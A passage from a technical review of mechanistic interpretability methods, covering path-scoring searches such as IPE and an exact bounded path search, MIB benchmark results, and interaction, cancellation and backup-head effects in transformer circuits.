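Researchers who score paths instead of edges can score only a small fraction of them, so they need a reason to ignore the rest. A sound reason can guarantee that the search finds the important paths, but without one, researchers may miss strong paths and not know it.

### Patching a single path

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, short for Isolating Path Effects, search for complete paths from the word embeddings to the logits. Patching an edge lets the change spread to everything downstream, but IPE passes it along one path only. Take a path from the embeddings $a$ through components $b$ and $c$ to the logits. Let $x_b$ be what $b$ reads in the clean run and $f_b$ the function it computes. The change starts as the difference between the counterfactual and clean embeddings, and each component passes on its own response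 to it:

$$\delta_b = f_b(x_b + \delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \delta_c = f_c(x_c + \delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

IPE adds the last change to the clean residual stream just before the logits and measures how the prediction shifts. A second version uses no counterfactual input, and its starting change removes the embeddings' message ($\delta_a = -f_a(x_a)$).

The counterfactual version is the same as path patching with one path in the set. Every component on the path receives clean values from all its senders except the previous component on the path, as in the Treeify construction when a single copy of the input changes. In the two-layer example with $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(u) = u^2$, moving the input from 1 to 0 gives a starting change of −1. The first layer turns this into $0 - 2 = -2$, and the second into $(3-2)^2 - 3^2 = -8$, the same drop of 8 that patching gave for this path. IPE scores for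 single paths therefore also need not add up to the total effect. The advantage of IPE is that scoring a path requires recomputing only the components on it.

### Searching backwards from the logits

Even cheap scoring cannot cover every path in GPT-2 small, so Brunello and colleagues build paths backwards:

1. Start with a partial path that contains only the logits.
2. Extend it by each component that could feed its first node, and by the embeddings.
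3. Score each extension by changing the entire output of its new first node and passing the change along to the logits.
4. Discard extensions that score below a threshold. Save those that start at the embeddings as complete paths, and extend the others again.

For the counterfactual version, the score compares probabilities before the change ($P$) and after it ($P^*$), where $t$ is the right answer and $t'$ is the answer that fits the counterfactual input:

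$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(t') - P(t')}{P(t')} + \frac{P(t) - P^*(t)}{P^*(t)}\right)$$

A forward search from the embeddings could reuse the changes it has already computed. But an unfinished path's effect on the output would depend on everything downstream, so calculating it would take a full run of the model. Brunello and colleagues tried estimating this effect from gradients, but the estimates were poor in the early layers, where a wrong decision does the most damage. They also tried keeping a fixed number of the best candidates instead of using a threshold, and got similar results in limited tests.

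Discarding a partial path is safe only if none of its extensions can score higher than it does. Brunello and colleagues assume this, but it does not always hold. Suppose that $A = 3x$ and $B = -3x$ both feed $C = A + B$, which writes to the output, and that $x$ is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. $C$ is zero in both runs, so the partial path from $C$ to the output scores zero and the search drops it. The search therefore misses the paths through $A$ and $B$, although patching either one alone changes the output by 3. GPT-2 small contains opposing routes of this kind, for example from heads 0.1 and 3.0 into the S-inhibition heads.

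The threshold can also eliminate a strong effect that many paths share. If a partial path scores 1 and that score divides evenly among 50 extensions, each extension scores 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the search would keep the partial path but drop every extension. Neither problem shows up in the output, which lists only the paths that passed. IPE measures each listed path exactly, but it can't guarantee that the list includes the strongest paths.

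Brunello and colleagues compared their results with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With a threshold of $10^{-4}$, which corresponds to changes in probability of about 0.01%, IPE recovered 97.5% of the circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. They attribute the gap to the much larger number of possible edges. Part of it may also arise because links in the original circuit could pass through MLP layers, which IPE treats as separate nodes.

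These percentages do not count the components that a search includes from outside the known circuit. A lower threshold recovers more of the circuit but also includes more of the rest of the model, so high recovery alone is weak evidence of precision. The version that removes messages and the counterfactual version recovered somewhat different nodes of the circuit, and together they recovered all of them.

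The number of paths and the computation required grow exponentially as the threshold falls. Brunello and colleagues call this the core weakness of their method and consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models. Chen, Yang and colleagues instead limit the candidates by extracting chains of components they call "skill paths" from a finished circuit graph.

### A shared benchmark for circuits

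The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) makes it possible to compare IPE with edge methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) for four language models, and fixed the counterfactual inputs so that every method faces the same test. A method submits scores for the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from them, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

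$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual one, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Two scores then summarise the whole range of sizes, with $C_k$ as the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

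The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task. Higher is better, even when a circuit outperforms the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits depart from the full model's performance in either direction, so zero is best. If circuits of every size had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. Mueller and colleagues separated the two because earlier work had used "faithfulness" for both aims.

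Both integrals use a linear scale for size, so circuits with at most 1% of the edges determine only 1% of the score, although these are the ones a person might hope to read. A CMD of 0.02 could come from circuits that fail completely below 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly above that.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small: CPR / CMD | IOI, Qwen-2.5: CPR / CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5: CPR / CMD |
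|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (activations) | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| IPE, removing messages | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

On GPT-2 small, the counterfactual version of IPE scores nearly the same as exact edge patching. Its CPR and CMD scores must describe different circuits, because a circuit with a CPR of 2.24 would have a CMD of at least 1.24. The circuits for CPR are selected to favour helpful edges, while those for CMD favour edges with a large effect, whether positive or negative.

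On Qwen-2.5, a newer model with half a billion parameters, IPE is not far above random. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few edges, because the model has many more layers and the search kept revisiting the same edges on different paths. Exact edge patching also has a poor CMD on this model, so coverage may not be the only problem. Mueller and colleagues note that they had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They add that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. The same limitation applies to effects measured one path at a time.

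The benchmark accepts only scores for edges or nodes, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths found through it. This discards the information a path search is meant to provide. In the earlier example of component M, which passes on signals from A and B, the edge scores would again be the same whether M keeps the signals apart or adds them. The sums also count interactions more than once. In the two-layer example, the paths through $f_1$ lower the output by 8 and 5, so the edge from $f_1$ to the output would score 13, although patching that edge lowers the output by only 9. MIB scores therefore show whether a path search finds useful edges, but not whether the paths are right.

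Later entries have overtaken IPE on CPR for GPT-2 small. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a CPR of 2.43 for a method that averages the scores of three gradient methods and a trained mask over the edges. The same method reached 1.88 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, against IPE's 0.35. On CMD, IPE's 0.02 for GPT-2 small still equalled the best entries. IPE had results for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task, though Arad and colleagues caution that missing results may reflect limited access to hardware. They did not compare running times, which matter because IPE's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs.

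In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a method that modifies gradients had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. IPE has no score on this larger model. These stronger results all come from methods that score edges.

### Why the integral makes the search harder

Path contributions, which are integrated products of derivatives, require a different search. If the score were the gradient at a single input, each path would have one product, and the best route into a node would stay the best whatever came after it. The algorithm that Du and colleagues use relies on this property to find the strongest path in a single backward pass. Efficient methods can also find the $k$ strongest paths, because taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the task becomes finding the longest routes through a graph.

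An integral sums one product for each point on the integration line, and a route that is strong at one point may lead to an edge that is active only at another point. Suppose an input feeds A and B, each of these feeds C and D, and C and D feed the output. We split the integration line in half. In each product in the table, the first number is for the route from the input to C or D, and the second is for the edge from there to the output.

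| Path | First half | Second half | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | 4 × 0 | 0 × 3 | 0 |
| A → D | 4 × 1 | 0 × (−2) | 4 |
| B → C | 1 × 0 | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| B → D | 1 × 1 | 2 × (−2) | −3 |

Up to C, the route through A totals 4 and the route through B totals 3. An algorithm that keeps only the best route into each node would therefore drop B → C, which is the strongest path.

The greedy search for influence patterns in BERT, which adds the most influential node at each layer, would miss it too. The paths through A total $0 + 4 = 4$ and those through B total $6 - 3 = 3$, so the search would choose A and finish with A → D. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not find the best pattern, but it took only about half a minute per sentence on the grammar tests with one graphics card. They also compared 100 of the patterns it found with 1,000 random alternatives each. The attention-head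 patterns beat every alternative, and the word-position patterns beat 999.96 of them on average.

This shows that the patterns are unusually strong, but not that they are the strongest. A ten-word sentence has at least $10^{11}$ paths through BERT, or about $10^{10}$ per word. If one in a million were stronger than the path found, each word would have about 10,000 stronger paths, and the random samples would probably include none of them.

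Liu and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in a three-layer digit classifier. They built paths from the most important edges or neurons in each layer and compared them with the true ranking. To find all of the strongest paths they wanted, they had to examine about 100 times that number when they chose by edge, and about 10,000 times that number when they chose by neuron.

### An exact search for the strongest paths

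Liu and colleagues avoid these mistakes by replacing the partial score with a true upper bound. They arrange the paths in a tree of prefixes, where each prefix stands for all the complete paths that begin with it. Before the search starts, one backward pass from the output computes, for every neuron $i$ and every point $t$ on the integration line, the largest size that the rest of any path could have:

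$$R_i(t) = \max_j \left|\frac{\partial j}{\partial i}(t)\right| R_j(t), \qquad R_{\text{output}}(t) = 1$$

Here $j$ ranges over the neurons in the next layer. If $v_t$ is the product along a prefix that ends at $i$, including the change in input and the weight of that point in the integral, then every path $p$ that continues the prefix satisfies

$$|C_p| \le \sum_t |v_t|\, R_i(t)$$

The search keeps a queue of path prefixes, ordered from largest bound to smallest. It repeatedly removes the first prefix and adds its extensions to the queue. When a path is complete, the search replaces its bound with its exact contribution.

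In the example, the largest sizes after C are 0 and 3 in the two halves, and after D they are 1 and 2. After either A or B they are therefore 1 and 3. The bound for A is $4 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 = 4$, and the bound for B is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 7$. The search then runs as follows:

| Step | Front of the queue | Action | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (at most 7) | Extend it | B → C (6), A (at most 4), B → D (3) |
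| 2 | B → C (6) | Return it as the strongest path | A (at most 4), B → D (3) |
| 3 | A (at most 4) | Extend it | A → D (4), B → D (3), A → C (0) |
| 4 | A → D (4) | Return it as the second strongest | B → D (3), A → C (0) |

The search returned the strongest path without calculating either path through A. This result is guaranteed because every path not yet returned belongs to exactly one entry in the queue, and no path can exceed the bound on its entry. When a complete path reaches the front, its exact size is at least as large as every remaining bound, so no remaining path can be stronger. The search can also stop at any time, and the paths returned so far will be the strongest, in order.

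The bound takes absolute values before summing, so opposing effects cannot cancel. IPE's partial scores are net effects, which opposing extensions can reduce to zero. Keeping a separate bound for each point on the line also saves computation. If the example used 3, the largest value in either half, for both halves, the bounds for A and B would be 12 and 9, and the search would extend A first and calculate all four paths before returning the strongest.

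### How far the exact search scales

On a MacBook Pro with 36 GB of memory, the search took 11 minutes to find the 100,000 strongest of the roughly $10^{28}$ paths in Liu and colleagues' 12-layer network. Its memory use peaked at 80 GB, so the operating system had to compress data and move some to disk, which may have slowed the search.

In their tests, running time at first grew more slowly than the number of paths requested, but approached proportional growth near 100,000 paths. It was also roughly proportional to the number of neurons per layer, but grew faster than the number of layers.

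These measurements don't guarantee that the search will be fast on other networks. If the bounds are loose, many weak prefixes look promising and the search has to extend them all. Liu and colleagues know of no algorithm that solves this problem with a guaranteed running time. Lu and colleagues had already concluded that the integral rules out the standard efficient approach, dynamic programming, which reuses the best route into each node.

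The guarantee of exactness covers the ranking of contributions calculated at a finite number of points on the integration line. For the silent neuron in the digit classifier, the number of points made little difference. On the vast majority of images, more than 90% of the top paths with 64 points were also top paths with 512. The returned paths could still explain only a small share of the output, even if they are the strongest hundred thousand of $10^{28}$.

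Liu and colleagues have not scaled the search to language models. The derivatives between a single pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes, so the search would have to recompute them as needed. In one test, an option that stores groups of similar candidates as one entry cut the queue from 3.7 million entries to about 200,000, but it made searches 1.8 to 12 times slower. Treating whole attention heads as nodes, as IPE does, would leave far fewer paths to search. But a head contains many neurons, each with its own bound and its own connections to the next layer, which makes it harder to find a bound tight enough to rule out most paths.

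## Interaction, cancellation and backup between paths

Patching the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ in the small two-layer network lowered the output by 8. Restoring the same path in the counterfactual run raised the output by 4, and the gradient integral gave the path a contribution of 6. All three figures are correct, because the path's effect depends on the activations in the rest of the network. The second layer squares the sum of two signals, so the amount one signal adds depends on the size of the other.

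### One path, several effects

Liu and colleagues use "context" to mean the other paths that an experimenter patches at the same time. In the two-layer network, the long path's effect depends only on which input the path through $f_1$ alone carries. The long path adds $(2+1)^2 - 1^2 = 8$ if that path carries the clean input and $2^2 - 0^2 = 4$ if it carries the counterfactual input.

The Shapley value combines these effects into one score. It adds the paths one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of adding each path. The path through $f_1$ alone comes before the long path in half of the orders, so the long path's Shapley value is $(8 + 4)/2 = 6$. No patching experiment on this path gives 6, because its effect is 8 in half of the contexts and 4 in the other half.

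The gradient contribution is also 6, but the two methods do not always agree. According to Liu and colleagues, they are guaranteed to agree if the output is multilinear in the paths' separate copies of the input, meaning that it changes linearly with each copy when the others stay fixed. Their network $d = a + b - ab$ meets this condition. The two-layer network does not, because its output contains $4x_3^2$. Its scores still agree because both methods assign each term with only one copy entirely to that copy's path. They split the only shared term, $4x_3x_2$, in half because each copy appears in it once.

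If $f_1$ cubes its input instead of squaring it, the agreement fails:

| Path | Gain when restored | Drop when patched | Shapley value | Gradient contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through $f_0$, then $f_1$ | 8 | 26 | 17 | 18 |
| Through $f_1$ only | 1 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Sum | 9 | 45 | 27 | 27 |

The cube contains the term $12x_3^2x_2$. The Shapley value splits this term equally between the two paths, while the integral gives two-thirds of it to the long path because that path's copy of the input, $x_3$, is squared. Under either method the attributions total 27, so both satisfy completeness and that property is no reason to prefer one over the other.

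The two methods differ more when one signal can switch another off. In the veto neuron $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$, with $a$ going from 0 to 1 and $b$ from 0 to 2, both gradient contributions were zero. The Shapley values are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, because $a$ adds 1 and $b$ then removes it if $a$ changes first, and neither changes the output if $b$ changes first. When a network outputs the larger of $2x$ and $x$, the integral at $x = 1$ gives the two paths 2 and 0, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. The Shapley value therefore gives some credit to a path that matters only when another is missing.

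However, computing an exact Shapley value for one of $k$ paths requires measuring its effect in $2^{k-1}$ contexts. That is 8 contexts for four paths and more than 500 million for 30. Averaging can also hide opposite effects that cancel. A path that adds 5 in half of the contexts and subtracts 5 in the other half has a score of zero.

### The bypass around every component

The same problem affects ordinary activation patching, because patching a component changes one group of paths while all the others keep their values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide the total effect of switching from the counterfactual input $c'$ to the clean input $c$ into three parts:

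$$\text{total effect} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

The PIE is, as before, the gain from restoring component $M$ alone. The pure direct effect (PDE) is their full name for the direct effect around $M$, the gain from switching everything else. The interaction effect is what remains:

$$\text{INT} = Y(c) - Y(c', M(c)) - Y(c, M(c')) + Y(c')$$

For $f_0$ in the two-layer network, these four outputs are 12, 6, 2 and 0. The PIE is therefore 6, the PDE is 2 and the interaction is 4. Noising $f_0$ lowers the output by 10, which is the PIE plus the interaction.

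In a transformer, the residual stream provides a bypass around every component. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. Later layers receive the sum of the component's output and its bypass, and any nonlinear operation on that sum can make the component's effect depend on what the bypass carries.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on two distances and a curvature:

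$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ is the change in its bypass. $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the final output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the example, $f_0$ changes by 2, the bypass changes by 1, and the second derivative of $A^2 + A$ is 2, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$. The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass stays the same, or if the rest of the network is linear in the region between the runs.

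Similar prompts keep both distances short, so noising and denoising should then rank components in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by computing the rank correlation between NIE and PIE over all the heads of GPT-2 small:

| Task | Counterfactual prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
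| IOI | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The same sentence with a different gender cue | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |

In larger models, the rankings can be almost uncorrelated. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

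Interaction is much rarer in the artificial models that researchers use to check circuit-finding methods. These are small transformers compiled from a program, so the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and pair of inputs. The compiler stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so different signals seldom enter the same nonlinear operation. A method can therefore succeed on most of these models even if it cannot handle interaction.

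### Heads that depend on the rest of the circuit

In the IOI circuit, a single head's measured effect can depend strongly on the choice between noising and denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using unrelated names as the counterfactual. The effects below are in logit difference, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
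|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 in the counterfactual run improves the model's performance more than restoring any other head, but removing its signal from the clean run (noising) reduces performance only slightly. Noising head 9.6 even improves performance, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this head, one of the three main name movers, makes the right answer less likely.

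Denoising misses different heads. The induction head 5.5 helps detect a repeated name, but the counterfactual sentence has no repeated name, and restoring this head alone does not give the later heads everything they need. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising includes only head 5.5. These rankings are based on averages across prompts, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

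### Why single scores do not predict the effect of a group

Researchers often use single-component scores to choose a set of components and then ablate the whole set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set $S$ is

$$Y(c) - Y(c, S(c')) = \sum_{M \in S} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

The cross-interaction xINT of a pair is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. Larger groups have further terms for effects that their smaller subsets do not explain. The same algebra applies to paths. In the two-layer network with the square, the two paths through $f_1$ have a cross-interaction of $9 - (8 + 5) = -4$. This accounts for the whole difference between the sum of the four single-path drops, 16, and the total effect, 12.

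A set of 26 heads has about 67 million possible interactions, and scores for individual heads include none of them. Their combined effect can be large. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller with all 144 on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The heads outside the circuit explain this result. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already lost its signal. The same heads therefore support the right name in the first case and the wrong name in the second, so calling them helpful or harmful makes little sense without specifying the circuit's state.

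Interaction can also reveal a mistake in an accepted description. In the year task, an earlier study described the first MLP layers of GPT-2 small mainly as a chain in which later layers rely on earlier ones. In a pure chain, ablating one layer would make the others matter less. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and MLP 2 alone by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the two separate drops combined (0.891). Each layer matters more when the other is missing, which suggests that they partly do the same job.

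### Redundant causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two examples from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. In the first, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. This is called overdetermination, and a test that removes one cause at a time finds neither. In the second, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's then flies through the space where the bottle was, so Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. Removing her throw still doesn't save the bottle, because Billy's rock then hits it.

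Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination, because an experimenter who has found the main component can ablate it and see which others start to matter. With overdetermination, there may be no obvious component to start with. Mueller therefore endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use denoising as well as noising. He also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated exact overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do similar things usually add to each other's effects, so removing one still has a measurable effect.

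Mueller also gives an example of cancellation, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. The boulder endangers the hiker along one path and saves the hiker along another, and the two effects cancel. A chain of strong edges in a circuit therefore does not show that its first node affects the output. Mueller advises reading each edge as a local relationship unless all influence has to pass through the middle node.

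A stricter rule, keeping only nodes that affect the final output, can leave out the inputs to a node it keeps. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, included a feature that promotes the next number, but no edges led into that feature. Its inputs were missing because they did not affect the model's final answer enough to pass the test. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the output to explain. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

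### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found preemption in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. In most layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also disturbs everything downstream.

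Two downstream changes partly compensated for the loss. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which usually lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues do not know why the effect arises.

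Two toy functions show why a small ablation effect is ambiguous. Let $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally has the value $u$. If $f = -x$, the two paths cancel and $y$ is always zero. If $f$ is a backup that is zero while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is set to zero, $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero therefore leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases. Path patching can hold $f$ at its original value while changing $x$, which reveals an effect of size $u$ in both cases. The value of $f$ in the intact run distinguishes them, since it is $-u$ under cancellation and zero for a backup.

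### Finding dormant backups

A backup that does nothing in the intact model is hard to find by examining the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone. No score based only on those measurements can separate them. Their method, CoAx, starts from a set $S$ of primary components that the researcher already knows, and scores every other component $u$ by how much its effect grows once $S$ is gone:

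$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits after ablating the components in the subscript, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to logits that affect the model's probabilities. The change in a component's effect is the sum of its interactions with every subset of $S$, so each candidate needs only two ablations instead of a search over combinations.

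On the IOI task, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. CoAx recovered these backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score based on the intact model had an AUC of 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage they caused, gave an AUC of only 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

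To test whether the recovered heads do the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely. The incomplete circuit and the full model responded differently to losing the name movers, and adding the eight heads to the circuit reduced this mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24.

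The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. CoAx scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. CoAx also requires knowing the primary components in advance. Even the eight IOI backups are an imperfect benchmark, because Wang and colleagues chose them using a threshold they described as arbitrary.

The backups are also a mixed group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the four that behave most like name movers. For three of them, noising had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact, although their negative interaction scores might have suggested that they stand in for the name movers. The largest change came from head 11.2, which hurts the model by 0.36 in the intact network and helps it by 0.24 once the name movers lose their signal. This change is more than half of the total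 of about 1.06 for all eight heads, so most of the measured compensation comes from a head that switches from hurting the model to helping it, not from an idle copy of a name mover.

### Alternative routes to the same fact

Redundancy can also extend over many layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) study prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They look for a smallest sequence of layers whose processing of the name is enough for the model to answer "German". Each step in their paths is a whole layer acting on the name, so these paths are coarser than those in the earlier sections.

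The search first finds the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. It then tries to skip as many layers as possible, filling the skipped ones with activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. A second search allows the path to end later. Hochman and colleagues ran both on 2,000 prompts for each of two models:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps, primary path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
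| Average final layer, primary path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average number of steps, alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average final layer, alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, the start of the primary path also worked with the end of the alternative one. There are probably more paths than the search found, because it is greedy and looks for only two per prompt.

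The experiment shows that later layers can take over when the experimenter blocks earlier ones, but it doesn't show that the model uses these alternative paths in normal operation. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that this ability could be a leftover from training. The alternative paths also depend on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the path's own signal instead of activations from another prompt, the average final layer of the alternative paths in LLaMA moved from 13.9 to 17.7. The primary path hardly changed, although the search limits how late it can end.

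### Pinning the backups in place

If backups distort the score of a primary component, an experimenter can stop them from responding. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, do this with witnesses, an idea from the philosophy of causation. A witness is a component downstream of the patched set that the experimenter holds at its original value. In the rock-throwing example, holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle means that the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. For a patched set $M$ and witnesses $W$, the NIE becomes

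$$\text{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(c) - Y\big(c,\, M(c'),\, W(c)\big)$$

On the IOI task, pinning reverses the order of the two groups:

| | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| NIE without witnesses | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| NIE averaged over sets of witnesses | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Pinning a head is the same operation as freezing it in path patching, so the score measures the effect along paths that avoid the witnesses. Because the score is averaged over randomly chosen witnesses, the researcher does not need to know which heads are backups. The result does not contradict the figure of 0.14, which is how much the model loses when the name movers lose their signal and everything else can respond.

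Testing every combination of patched components and witnesses is impossible in a large model, so the same researchers developed JuntaLearner, which gives each attention head an adjustable score. In each round, it draws several sets of heads, with high-scoring heads more likely to be chosen, then patches each set and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. It then uses gradients to adjust the scores. The sets start large to expose effects that need several heads at once, then shrink to separate the effects of individual heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, they go from 142 heads to 7.

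The researchers compared the resulting circuits on five tasks in three models. They measured how much of the behaviour disappears when they patch the circuit, how much the circuit preserves by itself, and how much more it affects its own task than the others. These averages give extra weight to small circuits, and higher is better:

| Method | Behaviour removed | Behaviour preserved | Specific to the task |
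|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than patching heads one at a time. The tuned version has a clearer lead, but the researchers chose its settings using the same scores that appear in the table. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was slower than exact patching.

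Witness pinning contributes little to these results, and the standard setting for all three models uses no witnesses. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, and improved only the specificity score on Qwen3. Training on sets of heads instead of single heads helped on every model. Sampling sets can also expose a backup, because a primary head and its backup sometimes fall into the same patched set.

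### Removing interaction or reporting it

Each way of removing interaction from a score changes what the score measures. Denoising leaves out INT, but it also makes most of the heads that detect the repeated name look useless. Swapping the two names makes INT small, but the counterfactual sentence then also contains a repeated name, and noising no longer ranks any of the four induction heads in the top 26. Pinning measures only the routes that remain open. Shapley values average over all contexts, including many that may never occur in normal use.

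Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues propose treating interaction as a finding, as epidemiologists often do. They cite a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which drinking alcohol seemed to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. A single average effect for alcohol would have hidden this difference, which was the most useful result. Similarly, a large interaction in a network indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on what else is active.

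An interaction score is still hard to interpret by itself. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive INT, but their relationships with the S-inhibition heads are opposite. Ablating an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads matter less, because they act through it, and makes the negative name movers less harmful. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues could interpret these scores because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating them in groups. In a model that nobody has studied this way, INT can help researchers choose which heads to examine, but it does not identify the mechanism.

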